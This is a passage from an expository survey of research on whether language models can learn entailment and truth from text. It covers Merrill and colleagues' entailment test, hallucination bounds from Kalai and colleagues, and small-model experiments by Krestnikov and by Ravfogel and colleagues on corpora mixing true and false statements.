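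A perfect predictor's output also depends on what the writers of its text say. If they state only truths, it never produces a falsehood, but if 30% of those who name Australia's capital name Sydney, it names Sydney 30% of the time and is still a perfect predictor. Mathematical results about text and truth therefore start from assumptions about how writers choose what to say.

### Entailment in the words of ideal speakers

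The order in which people say things carries information about what their sentences mean. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sentence "I have two cats". A speaker is unlikely to follow it with "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing. "One is orange" is a natural continuation because it is compatible with the first sentence and adds information. William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen had formalized this observation in 2022, proving that, given certain assumptions about speakers, the probabilities of a perfect predictor determine which sentences entail which.

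Their simplest speaker is uniformly truthful. This speaker observes the state of the world and picks each sentence at random, with equal probability, from all the sentences that are true in it. Ending the text is one of the options, and it counts as a sentence that is always true. Let p(x, y) be the probability that a text begins with sentence x and continues with y, and let p(x, end) be the probability that it stops after x. Then x entails y if and only if

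p(x, y) = p(x, end).

Suppose there are three equally likely worlds. Australia's capital is Canberra in the first and Sydney in the second, and Australia has no capital in the third. Speakers can say "Canberra is the capital of Australia", say "Australia has a capital", or stop. In the first world, they do each with probability 1/3. In the second, they can only say that Australia has a capital or stop, each with probability 1/2. In the third, they can only stop.

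A text that begins with the Canberra sentence and continues with "Australia has a capital" has probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27. A text that stops after the Canberra sentence has the same probability, so the test correctly detects an entailment. In the reverse order, "Australia has a capital" followed by the Canberra sentence again has probability 1/27, or about 0.04, but a text that stops after "Australia has a capital" has probability 0.12, because speakers in the Sydney world also stop there.

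Real speakers do not choose true sentences at random. The theorem therefore also covers Gricean speakers, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people try to be truthful and informative without saying too much. In world w, having said x, a Gricean speaker says y with a probability proportional to

exp(I(y | x, w) − c(y)).

Here I is the information that y gives a listener who has already heard x. It is negative if y is false and zero if y is true but adds nothing. The cost c(y) is higher for long or complicated sentences. For these speakers the test becomes

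T(x, y) = log p(x, y) − log p(x, end) − log p(y, y) + log p(y, end),

and a value of zero indicates that x entails y.

The first two terms compare saying y after x with stopping after x. If x entails y, then y adds no information after x, so only the effort of saying it makes it less likely than stopping. The last two terms measure that effort. Repeating y never adds information, so the ratio of p(y, y) to p(y, end) reflects effort alone. If effort makes y a tenth as likely as stopping, both ratios are 0.1 when x entails y, and T is zero. If y does add information after x and is therefore half as likely as stopping, the first ratio is 0.5 and T is log 5, or about 1.6.

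A zero can also arise because T averages over worlds, so a high value in some can cancel a low value in others, a problem later acknowledged in an erratum. For example, in most worlds where "Anna bought a lottery ticket" is true, "Anna won the jackpot" is false, so speakers avoid saying it. In the few where she won, the news is so striking that speakers nearly always report it. The average can then match that of an entailed sentence, even though the two sentences are seldom true together.

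The test also needs speakers with different beliefs. If everyone believed that Canberra was the capital, only the Canberra world would contribute to the probabilities. "Australia has a capital" would then pass the test for entailing that Canberra is the capital, because no speaker would assert the first while rejecting the second. Even with a perfect predictor of such text, the test would give the same result for a universally held belief as for a logical consequence.

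However, Merrill and colleagues let w stand for a speaker's beliefs, which need not be true. In the three-world example, the test would report the same entailments if we doubled the number of speakers who believe in Sydney and halved the number who believe in Canberra. The test shows which sentences follow from others but does not show which are true.

Applying the test requires estimating sentence probabilities, and counting sentences in a corpus works only for very short sentences. The 2022 estimate assumes roughly 20 plausible choices for each next word, so each extra word multiplies the required corpus by about 20. Guaranteeing close to the right probabilities for four-word sentences takes about 10^10 training sentences, roughly as much text as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Ten-word sentences require about 10^17, ten million times as many.

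A neural network might need far less text, because it can estimate the probability of sentences it has never encountered. But the test uses p(y, y), the probability that someone says the same sentence twice in a row. Immediate repetition is so rare that misjudging it badly barely raises a model's log-loss, so even an excellent predictor of ordinary text might fail the test. In a simulation with three possible worlds and seven utterances, a simple model that predicted each utterance from the previous two distinguished entailed pairs from others better than raw counts did. However, its training text came from simulated Gricean speakers.

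### The entailment test on real models

In 2024 Merrill and colleagues tried the test on human language, using probabilities from six model families, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. Crowd workers had built four of their sentence-pair datasets, and others targeted particular constructions, such as "and" and "or". They measured success as the chance that the test ranks a random entailed pair and a random non-entailed pair in the right order. Guessing would score 50%.

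According to the theorem, entailed pairs should have values near zero and other pairs should have higher values. On all four general collections, entailed pairs instead had the higher values. When reversed, the test did better than guessing, and generally better than a baseline designed to pick up clues from sentence length. Models that predicted text better tended to do better on the reversed test. Across versions of the model Pythia-12b saved at different stages of training, success on three of the collections rose sharply after about a billion tokens.

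The reversal was much the same when Merrill and colleagues left out contradictory pairs, so contradictions do not explain it. Those pairs should have low values in any case, because speakers rarely contradict themselves. An entailed sentence was still a more likely continuation than a merely compatible one. Some kinds of pairs did follow the theorem, including those that depended on "and" and "or" and most of those that depended on numbers.

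The most likely source of the problem is the assumption that speakers avoid redundancy. Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and other web text for sentences that the five preceding sentences already entailed. After checking the candidates by hand, they found that the share of such sentences ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news articles. They estimate that Gricean speakers would produce such a sentence less than once in 20,000, so even the Wikipedia rate is about 50 times higher than the assumption predicts. About 44% of the redundant sentences were repetitions, as when a reviewer complained of finding a lemon in a beer and then added that it was not an orange but a lemon. Another 36% were summaries or conclusions.

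The reversal may occur because people repeat themselves in case the listener missed something. If so, stating x several times before y should restore the direction that the theorem predicts. Merrill and colleagues tried this, and the test stayed reversed. They favour the explanation that a conclusion is easier to take in after the reasons for it, so saying x can reduce the effort of saying y. If the reduction is large when x entails y, entailed pairs will have higher values. This account is tentative, because it does not predict which constructions will follow the original theorem. They also concede that systematic errors in the models' probabilities could have produced the reversal.

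The experiment is good evidence that text probabilities carry information about entailment and that better predictors capture more of it. It is weaker evidence that a model's probabilities could set its standard of logic on their own. Merrill and colleagues compared the test's values with human judgements of entailment to learn whether higher or lower values indicated entailment. Someone who had only the probabilities and the theorem would have got this direction wrong for most of the results.

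### Errors from error-free text

Knowing what follows from a sentence doesn't help much if the sentence is false. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to errors even when the training text has none, by comparing text generation with a task that looks easier, judging whether a given string is valid.

They divide the plausible strings into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. In their "Is-It-Valid" task, half the examples come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task. It accepts a string as valid if it gives the string a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. They then prove that

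generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the strings it accepts and the share of real text those strings make up.

The proof covers both ways to misclassify a string. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. The error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the Is-It-Valid examples, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the misclassification rate. For the other case, suppose the model rejects valid strings that make up 30% of real text. A calibrated model must then place about 30% of its probability on strings it rejects. Very little of this can fall on the valid ones, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of it falls on errors.

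A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is less than 0.006. If the birthday appears nowhere in the training text, no classifier can be expected to do better than chance. Accepting every date or rejecting every date is wrong on half of the examples, because half of them are errors. Suppose 30% of questions concern such birthdays and writers always answer with a date. The misclassification rate is then at least about 15%, and a calibrated model will generate wrong dates for nearly 30% of the questions.

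Kalai and colleagues use a statistical method due to Alan Turing to estimate how much a corpus leaves out. If we remove a random birthday statement from the corpus, it is new to the rest of the corpus exactly when that person's birthday appears nowhere else. The share of statements that appear once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next statement would be new. This is why they tie the error rate to facts seen once, as in the earlier example of a corpus where 20% of birthdays appear exactly once.

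The full theorem also subtracts a term for chance variation, which shrinks as the corpus grows. With 20% of facts seen once and no miscalibration, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million training examples and about 19% for a billion. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method that comes close to this minimum by memorising every birthday in the text and guessing the others at random.

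Several papers have since examined this bound or the 2024 theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala that it derives from. *Innovation* (2026) separates the claim that a calibrated model must sometimes produce falsehoods from the claim about how often it does so. It also points out that one form of the 2024 bound becomes uninformative once the corpus is large enough. Keeping the bound informative for large corpora requires an extra assumption about how regular the probabilities of facts are. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that in simulations by Miao and Kearns, changing the share of novel facts in the training set changed the rate of false output as the theory predicted.

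The bound applies to facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, where knowing one person's gives no clue to anyone else's. Coherence can't help with these facts because nothing else in the text bears on them. A corpus does contain other text that bears on claims about capital cities, such as mentions of parliaments, embassies and maps. Models also make errors for reasons other than missing facts. The model that miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" handled the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly.

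### Calibration and the option of not answering

A model can avoid every error by answering "I don't know" to everything. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful error-free system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says that it doesn't know. Such systems are possible, but their theorem implies that they are badly calibrated as models of text. People who write about a birthday usually state the date, and a model that reproduces this pattern will also state dates for people whose birthdays were not in its training text.

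Training on log-loss tends to push δ towards zero, because whenever δ is not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all accepted strings by some common factor and rescaling would lower the loss. But a small δ does not ensure that a model's output is mostly true, since a model that gave every string the same probability would have a δ of zero while producing mostly falsehoods. Calibration in this sense means that the model matches one overall feature of the text. Nakkiran and colleagues measured a different kind of calibration by comparing confidence with correct answers.

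Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer when it is unsure. In a summary of their work, Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations, their term for plausible falsehoods, are inevitable. They argue that hallucinations persist because of grading that gives one point for a right answer and none for admitting ignorance, as nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed do. Under such grading, guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than answering "I don't know".

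They propose that a test should state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability q of being right then has an expected score of q − (1 − q)t/(1 − t), which is positive only if q is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and a randomly guessed birthday has an expected score of almost −9. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the work published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) again blame both pretraining and grading for hallucinations.

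The scoring rule rewards honesty only for a model whose confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is sure of a common mistake will still give it as an answer. Deducting points for wrong answers also requires a grader who has the right ones, so this remedy relies on information from outside the model.

*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) considers yes-or-no questions in a language expressive enough to describe computer programs and arithmetic. Any program that must answer every such question will get some wrong. If the program may abstain, it can avoid all errors by never answering, so the useful question is how large a class of questions it can answer with a guarantee of being right.

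*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows, however, that saying less does not always prevent errors. The paper studies algorithms that must generate strings from an unknown target language. For any error rate above zero, it constructs a collection of languages for which no algorithm can get below that rate, no matter how little of the target language it covers. This is a worst-case result about specially constructed collections, and does not predict error rates for English text.

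### Popular falsehoods are probable text

Real corpora contain errors and half-truths. Kalai and colleagues leave these out of their mathematics because they consider it obvious that a model fitted to false statements will tend to reproduce them. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, to show that models can repeat familiar mistakes. The paper notes that a wrong answer is therefore not always a random guess.

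More text reduces errors about rare facts but not the repetition of popular falsehoods. If a corpus grows tenfold with the same mix of writers, a question is less likely to concern a fact missing from it, and the error rate that Kalai and colleagues predict also falls. But 30% of the writers still call Sydney the capital, and the larger sample only lets the model estimate that share more accurately. A perfect predictor would make no mistakes through ignorance of rare facts, but it would still repeat every popular falsehood as often as the writers do.

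Comparing a model's answers with each other exposes scattered guesses but not mistakes that many writers share. As the model approaches perfect prediction, the guesses disappear, and shared mistakes make up more of the remaining errors.

A perfect predictor would also reproduce the differences between texts that name Sydney and texts that name Canberra, and these differences may indicate which writers are better informed. Experiments with contradictory corpora can test whether real models use them. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training can reduce some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. In that case, however, part of the information comes from human ratings or correct answers.

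### Theorems that rule out every error

*Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure* (Bouyamourn, 2023) reaches the stronger-sounding conclusion that language models trained on text "are not factual". The paper treats each sentence as referring to a state of the world, and represents the facts by a function that marks whether each state obtains. It calls a language model factual if every sentence the model outputs refers to a state that obtains.

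The proof starts with any sentence the model outputs for a given corpus and prompt. That sentence is false under some possible assignment of facts. The model has no access to the facts themselves, so with the same corpus and prompt it would have produced the same sentence under that assignment. Those could be the actual facts, so the model's most probable output is not guaranteed to be true. Bouyamourn extends the argument to a corpus that contains only true statements, provided the output goes beyond what the corpus states.

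This definition of "factual" allows no errors, so a model that makes one mistake in a million answers fails it, as does a model that is always wrong. A model that happened never to err would meet the definition, but the theorem would still apply to it, because nothing in its training would have ruled out an error. Bouyamourn proves only that training does not guarantee a factual model. The paper acknowledges that the result does not mean models always hallucinate.

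The proof also holds the corpus fixed while it changes the facts. The same reasoning would show that no historian is factual, because we can imagine the same documents existing even if the events had been different. In practice, facts influence documents, as in the earlier example in which Australia chose Perth as its capital. Bouyamourn acknowledges in a footnote that encyclopedia writers have already encoded information about their environment as text. The theorem is therefore compatible with a model that tracks many facts reliably through what people write.

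The version for true corpora also treats sentences as logically unconnected, a simplification the paper lists among its limitations. If a corpus of truths includes "Canberra is the capital of Australia", then "Australia has a capital" must also be true, whether or not the corpus includes it. The paper proposes printing a sentence only if it paraphrases one in a verified set, which guarantees truth as long as the set is correct and the paraphrases are accurate. A model that could recognise entailment might safely print more sentences, and the entailment theorem suggests that text contains some of the information it would need.

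Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, use a different argument to conclude that models without hallucinations are mathematically impossible. They list all possible models and inputs, then define a "ground truth" that differs from the first model's output on the first input, from the second model's output on the second input, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. This result is compatible with the error-free database described by Kalai and colleagues because the two papers count errors differently. Mohsin and colleagues count any output other than the designated answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". They also choose the ground truth specifically to make each listed model wrong, so the theorem provides no reason to doubt an answer about Canberra.

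### Facts that leave a trace in text

The 2022 paper on entailment contains a more general theorem that helps classify these results. It applies to any relation of meaning between sentences and any account of how speakers produce text. A rule exists for determining the relation from a perfect predictor's probabilities if and only if every difference in the relation would change the probability of some text. The theorem does not provide the rule or guarantee that a computer could apply it.

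Similar reasoning applies to the truth of a single claim. Australia's choice of capital affects the probabilities of text, but the number of sentences that Jane Austen wrote on 17 November 1807 probably does not, so a perfect predictor could determine that number no better than anyone else. A birthday recorded only once falls between these cases, because a perfect predictor would reproduce it but a model's finite training sample may not include it.

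The evidence that text probabilities carry information about truth comes from the entailment theorem, the better-than-chance results on real models, and the fact that a perfect predictor of error-free text makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues show that real models must miss some of this information if they are calibrated to text and the facts are rare enough. Even a perfect predictor's most probable answer can be wrong when a falsehood is popular. Bouyamourn's theorem adds only that prediction does not guarantee truth.

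Even when a fact affects the probabilities of text, inferring the fact from those probabilities requires an assumption about the writers. Honest, well-informed people in a world where Australia's capital is Canberra could write exactly the same sentences as thoroughly deceived people in a world where it is Sydney. The two corpora would have the same probabilities and the same entailments, repetitions and agreements among sentences. Any method that uses only the text must therefore give the same answer about Canberra in both worlds, and that answer would be false in one of them.

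## Experiments that train small models on true and false text

Nobody knows how many pages in a large model's training corpus name Sydney as Australia's capital, or what else those pages get wrong. If such a model answers "Canberra", it could be because most writers say so, because the pages that say so are reliable, or because post-training corrected the model. To separate these explanations, some researchers write their own corpus and train a model on it from scratch. They then know which statements are true and how often each one occurs, and they can change the pattern of the falsehoods without changing their number.

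Models trained on identical corpora give identical answers whatever the facts are, and this limit applies to these experiments too. The experiments can still show which features of a corpus lead a model to treat the true statements in it differently from the false ones.

### Consistent authors, inconsistent models

An early experiment tested consistency alone. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, created 60 corpora in an artificial language whose sentences only rank one item above or below another. Fifteen simulated authors wrote each corpus. Each author wrote only sentences that agreed with its own consistent ranking, but the rankings only partly matched across authors. Betz and Richardson trained a separate model on each corpus to fill in missing words, and treated the probability it gave to "above" in a sentence as its degree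 of belief.

The models were not as consistent as the authors. If a ranks above b and b ranks above c, then a must rank above c. Betz and Richardson counted a violation whenever a model's credence in the conclusion was lower than the product of its credences in the two premises. In some models, more than 15% of the tested cases were violations.

Their explanation is that pretraining works like a separate vote on each sentence. Suppose three authors rank three items in the orders a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. Two put a above b and two put b above c, but only one puts a above c. A model that matches these frequencies has credences of 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33, and the last is less than the product of the first two, 0.44. These credences still obey the laws of probability because they are an average of three consistent rankings. A contradiction appears only if we treat every sentence with a credence above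 0.5 as a belief. However, the models also violated the multiplication rule of probability, which averaging does not explain.

Betz and Richardson then let each model write text based on its strongest beliefs and train on the result, mixed with some of the original corpus. Transitivity violations became less frequent. The models could even accept a new statement that contradicted something all the authors agreed on, without becoming less coherent as measured by the laws of probability. But no ranking in these corpora was the true one, so the experiment could not test whether more consistent models were more accurate.

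### Correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems

A program can check whether the solution to a math problem is correct. For *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) wrote a corpus of 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version of the corpus, the errors are random, so a solution that should end with 2x + 15 might end with 2x + 11. In the other, the errors follow one false rule for each type of problem, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

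Correct and incorrect solutions are equally common in both versions, so a perfect predictor of either corpus would give each of a problem's two solutions a probability of 0.5. A model that gives the correct one a higher probability is therefore not predicting perfectly.

Researchers usually test whether a model prefers correct solutions by comparing the correct solution with a single incorrect one. Pair accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which the model assigns the correct solution a higher probability. This measure can mislead because errors take many forms. Suppose the training text answers a problem correctly half the time and divides the other half equally among ten wrong answers. A model that copies these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. Pair accuracy is then 100%, because the right answer is more likely than any single wrong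 one, even though the model gives wrong answers half of the total probability.

Krestnikov therefore adds up the wrong answers. The program that generates the errors can produce only a limited number for each problem, about 12 on average, which makes it possible to list them all and compute

aggregate share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + the sum of P(error) over all possible errors).

In the ten-error example, the aggregate share is 0.5/(0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. A model that matches the frequencies of the main corpus, where each problem has one correct solution and only one of its possible errors, also scores 50%. This is the null value, the score of a competent model with no preference.

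Averaged over four training runs, the results were:

| Parameters | Random errors: pair accuracy | Random errors: aggregate share | Consistent false rule: aggregate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

By pair accuracy, models of every size strongly favour the truth over random errors. By aggregate share, only models with 86 million parameters favour it, and much less strongly.

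Weak models spread probability over many strings that never occurred in training, and the sum in the formula includes this probability. The low shares of the smaller models therefore do not mean that they favour errors. Krestnikov measured this effect by training models on a similar arithmetic corpus without errors, where the share should be 100%. It was 99.7% for the largest model but only 64.1% for the smallest. A bias this large could hide a slight preference for truth in the small models.

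When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the models never assigned the correct solution more than half of the probability. Its share was slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the shares rose to between 46.7% and 49.3%. The largest models gave similar results on a second corpus, in which correct and incorrect solutions belong to different problems, with shares of 59.4% against random errors and 50.1% against a consistent rule. On that corpus, the preference for correct solutions over random errors already appeared at 12 million parameters.

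Even the 59% figure needs some caution, because the aggregate share ignores strings that are neither the correct solution nor a listed error. A model that gave 50% probability to the correct solution, 35% to the listed errors and 15% to other strings would have a share of 59%, although it gave the correct solution no more probability than its frequency in the corpus. Krestnikov points out that a large model trained without errors scores close to 100%, but concedes that this does not rule out a bias in models trained on contradictions.

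Random and consistent errors also had different effects when Krestnikov made them more common. With four randomly wrong solutions for every correct one, the largest models gave the correct solution an aggregate share of 36.1%, above its 20% share of the corpus. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, small models favored the more common answer. They gave the false solution a higher probability in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% of pairs when 80% were false. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one false solution.

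### Compression and predictable errors

Krestnikov originally proposed that models favour truth because it is easier to compress. A model can store one correct rule and apply it to every problem, whereas it has to memorise each random error separately. A consistent false rule takes up about as little space as the true one, so models should favour it about as much. If this is right, models should assign more probability to the truth as the false system becomes more complicated.

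Two experiments seemed to confirm this prediction. The first, the central evidence in the original version of the paper, used corpora in which the false rule for each problem was picked at random from several. With two rules instead of one, the pair accuracy of the smallest models rose from 47% to 79%. But the aggregate share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, and with ten rules it fell to 38.7%.

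In the second experiment, a single false rule added a number from a table to the result of a multiplication. Krestnikov made the rule more complicated by enlarging the table from 1 entry to 64. In the largest models, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when it was compared only with the wrong answer in the corpus. When it was compared with every wrong answer the table could produce, its share fell from 55.6% to 51.3%.

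In both experiments, models became less able to predict which wrong answer would appear, so they gave each wrong answer less probability. The correct answer became more likely relative to any single wrong answer, but it did not take probability from the wrong answers as a group. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that more complicated falsehoods lose more, and now treats compression as a motivation for the experiments rather than a mechanism they demonstrate.

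The one-entry table is an exception to the results for consistent false rules. It adds the same number every time, yet the correct answer's share was still 55.6% in the largest models and 62.6% in the smallest. The rule affects only the first multiplication in a solution and leaves the other steps correct. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for the exception, so it remains unclear which properties a false rule needs to keep models from favoring the correct answer.

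Another experiment bears on whether models favor a falsehood less when it has to fit with other text. Krestnikov added verification steps that linked the falsely solved problems to other areas of mathematics. Pair accuracy rose from 47.2% to 70.9% in the smallest models and from 51.4% to 60.5% in the largest. We would expect this if the checks exposed the false rule. However, Krestnikov did not compute the aggregate share for this experiment, and pair accuracy had already been misleading in the experiment with several false rules.

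Krestnikov ran a better-controlled experiment that kept the list of possible errors fixed and changed only the method of choosing among them. Each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers. In one corpus, the wrong answer was picked at random. In another, the last digit of a number in the problem determined the wrong answer through a ten-entry table, a rule that a model can learn. Krestnikov trained models with between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters and tested them on new problems.

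When the errors were random, the correct answer had an aggregate share of 54.5% to 56.8%. Its share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7% when the errors followed the learnable rule. For rules that required adding two or three digits, which the models learned less well, the share was just below 50%. The advantage of truth therefore seems to depend on whether a model can predict the error from the problem.

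Even when the errors were learnable, the models favored the correct answer over the wrong answer that the rule selected. In models with 474 million parameters, the correct answer got about 65% of the probability divided between the two. Its share among all the answers was lower because the models also gave probability to other wrong answers. The models might have partly adopted the false system or become less confident in their arithmetic. The data cannot separate these explanations because Krestnikov kept only ratios of probabilities and deleted the models.

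Krestnikov also tested the contrast on ordinary prose, using 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. One version replaced each name with a random name of the same kind. Another replaced each name with the same substitute throughout, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text. They assigned the original paragraph a higher probability than the consistently altered one in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they did not favour the true version.

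With random substitutions, the original won 69.5% to 71.5% of comparisons. This figure is hard to interpret because the typical paragraph had eight names, each with many possible replacements, so the original would win nearly every comparison even if the model had no preference. The aggregate share did not resolve this problem, because single-name paragraphs had about 2,800 possible replacements and even a model trained only on original text gave the correct version a share of only 5.6%.

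### How recognising falsehood can lower log-loss

These experiments concern which answer a model favours. A model could also learn to recognise falsehoods because this helps it predict the text that follows. For example, a page that names Sydney as Australia's capital may get other capitals wrong too, so a model that detects the first mistake can better predict the rest of the page.

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) had already proposed that models infer from context whether a writer is truthful. They trained four-layer models on equations from simulated agents, some more truthful than others. They then tested the models on agents whose training equations covered only some of the arithmetic operations. When the training data contained a recognisable group of truthful agents, the models gave the correct answer a higher probability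 the more truthful the agent was. Without such a group, the results varied widely.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) removes every clue to whether a text is true except the statements themselves. Each text in the corpus has two statements that each pair a subject with an attribute, as in "Australia's capital, Canberra; France's capital, Paris". In a true text, both attributes are correct. In a false text, the corpus generator picks both at random from the full list of attributes.

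Suppose half of the texts are true and there are 512 possible attributes. A model has read "Australia's capital, Canberra; France's capital" and must predict the next word. If it ignores the first statement, its best prediction gives "Paris" a probability of about 0.5 and every other attribute about 0.001. Its loss is then 0.69 nats for a true text and 6.93 nats for a false one.

A model that has memorised the capitals can use the first statement to judge whether the text is true. "Canberra" is correct, so the text is almost certainly true, and the model can give "Paris" a probability close to 1, for a loss near zero. If the first statement had named Sydney, the model could spread its probability evenly over all 512 attributes, for a loss of 6.24 nats. Recognising whether the first statement is true lowers the loss by about 0.69 nats in either case.

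In general, if a share ρ of the texts is true and the list of attributes is long, the average saving approaches

−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ).

The average saving is greatest at ρ = 0.5. When 99% of the texts are true, as in most of the experiments, it is only about 0.06 nats, although a model that recognises a false text still saves about 4.6 nats on that text.

To find out how a network could carry out this test, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a very small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It had one layer and represented each word as a vector, or list of numbers. They could read from its weights what each word added to the vectors at later positions:

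1. A subject such as "Australia's capital" adds the attribute that usually follows it, "Canberra", and subtracts the subject itself.
2. An attribute subtracts itself and adds the subject it belongs to.
3. If the attribute is the usual one for that subject, these contributions largely cancel. Otherwise they remain and make the combined vector longer.
4. A normalisation step then rescales every vector to the same length. After a true statement there is less left over, so the signal for the next answer becomes relatively stronger and the prediction more confident.

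In symbols, a subject x followed by an attribute y contributes

−α₁e(x) + α₂e(subject of y) + β₁u(usual attribute of x) − β₂u(y),

where e and u are vectors for subjects and attributes, all at right angles to one another, and the α and β are positive numbers. If all four numbers are 1, the sum is zero for a true statement, while for a false one its squared length is 4.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that normalisation also creates a truth direction, along which true and false statements separate. When the network reaches the attribute, its vector contains a marker for the word and a marker for its position, each of length 1, plus half of the sum above. If all four numbers equal 1 and the other signals are left out, the vector's squared length is 2 for a true statement and 3 for a false one. Dividing by the length shrinks the position marker from 1 to about 0.71 for a true statement and about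 0.58 for a false one. A threshold of 0.65 on this component then separates true from false statements, whatever they are about. Without normalisation, no such linear boundary exists.

Training on an ordinary next-word objective was enough for the network to learn to compare the attribute in the text with the one it had memorised, though it learned nothing about why Canberra is the capital.

Next, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a version in which every weight could change, on a corpus with 99% true texts. The model memorised the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches of text and predicted them with near certainty even in false texts. A simple classifier could separate true from false texts using the model's internal state only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts. At about the same time, the model stopped predicting the correct attributes in false texts. It may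 have learned in this order because memorising the attributes lowers the loss by about 6 nats per prediction, while recognising false texts lowers it by only 0.06 on average.

A higher share of true texts delayed the second phase, but it still occurred when 99.9% of the texts were true. With no false texts, this model never developed the distinction, although the simpler network, which always gave equal weight to all earlier words, did.

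The same two phases appeared when Ravfogel and colleagues trained somewhat larger models on English sentences from a standard collection of facts. Each corpus covered a single relation, such as where people work, and again paired sentences that were either both true or both false. By the end of training, the models' final layer separated true from false almost perfectly.

### Scattered errors and consistent falsehoods

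In the experiments by Ravfogel and colleagues, the "true" attribute is the one that most texts give for a subject. If 99% of the texts had named Sydney as Australia's capital, the model would have memorised Sydney, and the same mechanism would have classified "Canberra" as false.

A corpus with two equally common systems would have no majority to learn from. Suppose half of the texts give the real capitals and the other half follow a fixed false list, with Sydney for Australia and Lyon for France. A model that uses the first statement to identify the list can predict whether "Paris" or "Lyon" comes next, which again lowers its loss on that word by 0.69 nats. The reduction would be the same if Lyon were the real capital, so training would encourage the model to distinguish the two lists without favouring either as true. Krestnikov's consistent false rules create a similar symmetry, and in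 most cases being correct gave a solution no advantage.

Random errors break the symmetry because, like the reports of Lewis's false witnesses, they seldom agree with one another. The true answer can therefore be the most common one in a corpus even if most writers get the question wrong. If 20% of writers give the right answer and the other 80% divide evenly among ten errors, each error is given by only 8% of writers. A model that copied these frequencies would assign the true answer the highest probability.

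This may partly explain a difference in the solutions that Krestnikov's models wrote themselves. Models with 86 million parameters solved 52.8% of test problems after training on random errors, but only 35.5% after training on consistent ones. The models always chose the most probable next token, so they could write a correct solution merely because the random errors divided the remaining probability.

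These results count against the strong reading of the sceptic's first premise, which says that a model sorts statements only by how common the claims were. Krestnikov's larger models treated equally common solutions differently depending on the pattern of the errors, and the models trained by Ravfogel and colleagues also used the truth of neighbouring statements. But in both cases the models responded to regularity in the text, which favours truth when errors follow no consistent pattern and helps it little or not at all against most consistent falsehoods.

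### From small models to large ones

Krestnikov's models are very small by current standards, even at 3.08 billion parameters, and the clearest results come from formal mathematics. The type of network may also matter. A 413-million-parameter model built like OpenAI's GPT-2 gave the correct answer only 51.2% of the time against random errors, while a newer design of almost the same size gave it 56.8% of the time. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

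The mechanism Ravfogel and colleagues describe also requires falsehoods to occur together in real text. They support this assumption with 2,913 news articles in which annotators labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, rather than whether its claims are true. An accurate report that nobody was hurt would contain a "false" event.

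Their tests on pretrained models are more direct. They gave Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, sentences about which language a person speaks. When the two preceding sentences were false instead of true, the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of about 4.5. Shifting the model's internal activations along a truth direction tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences.

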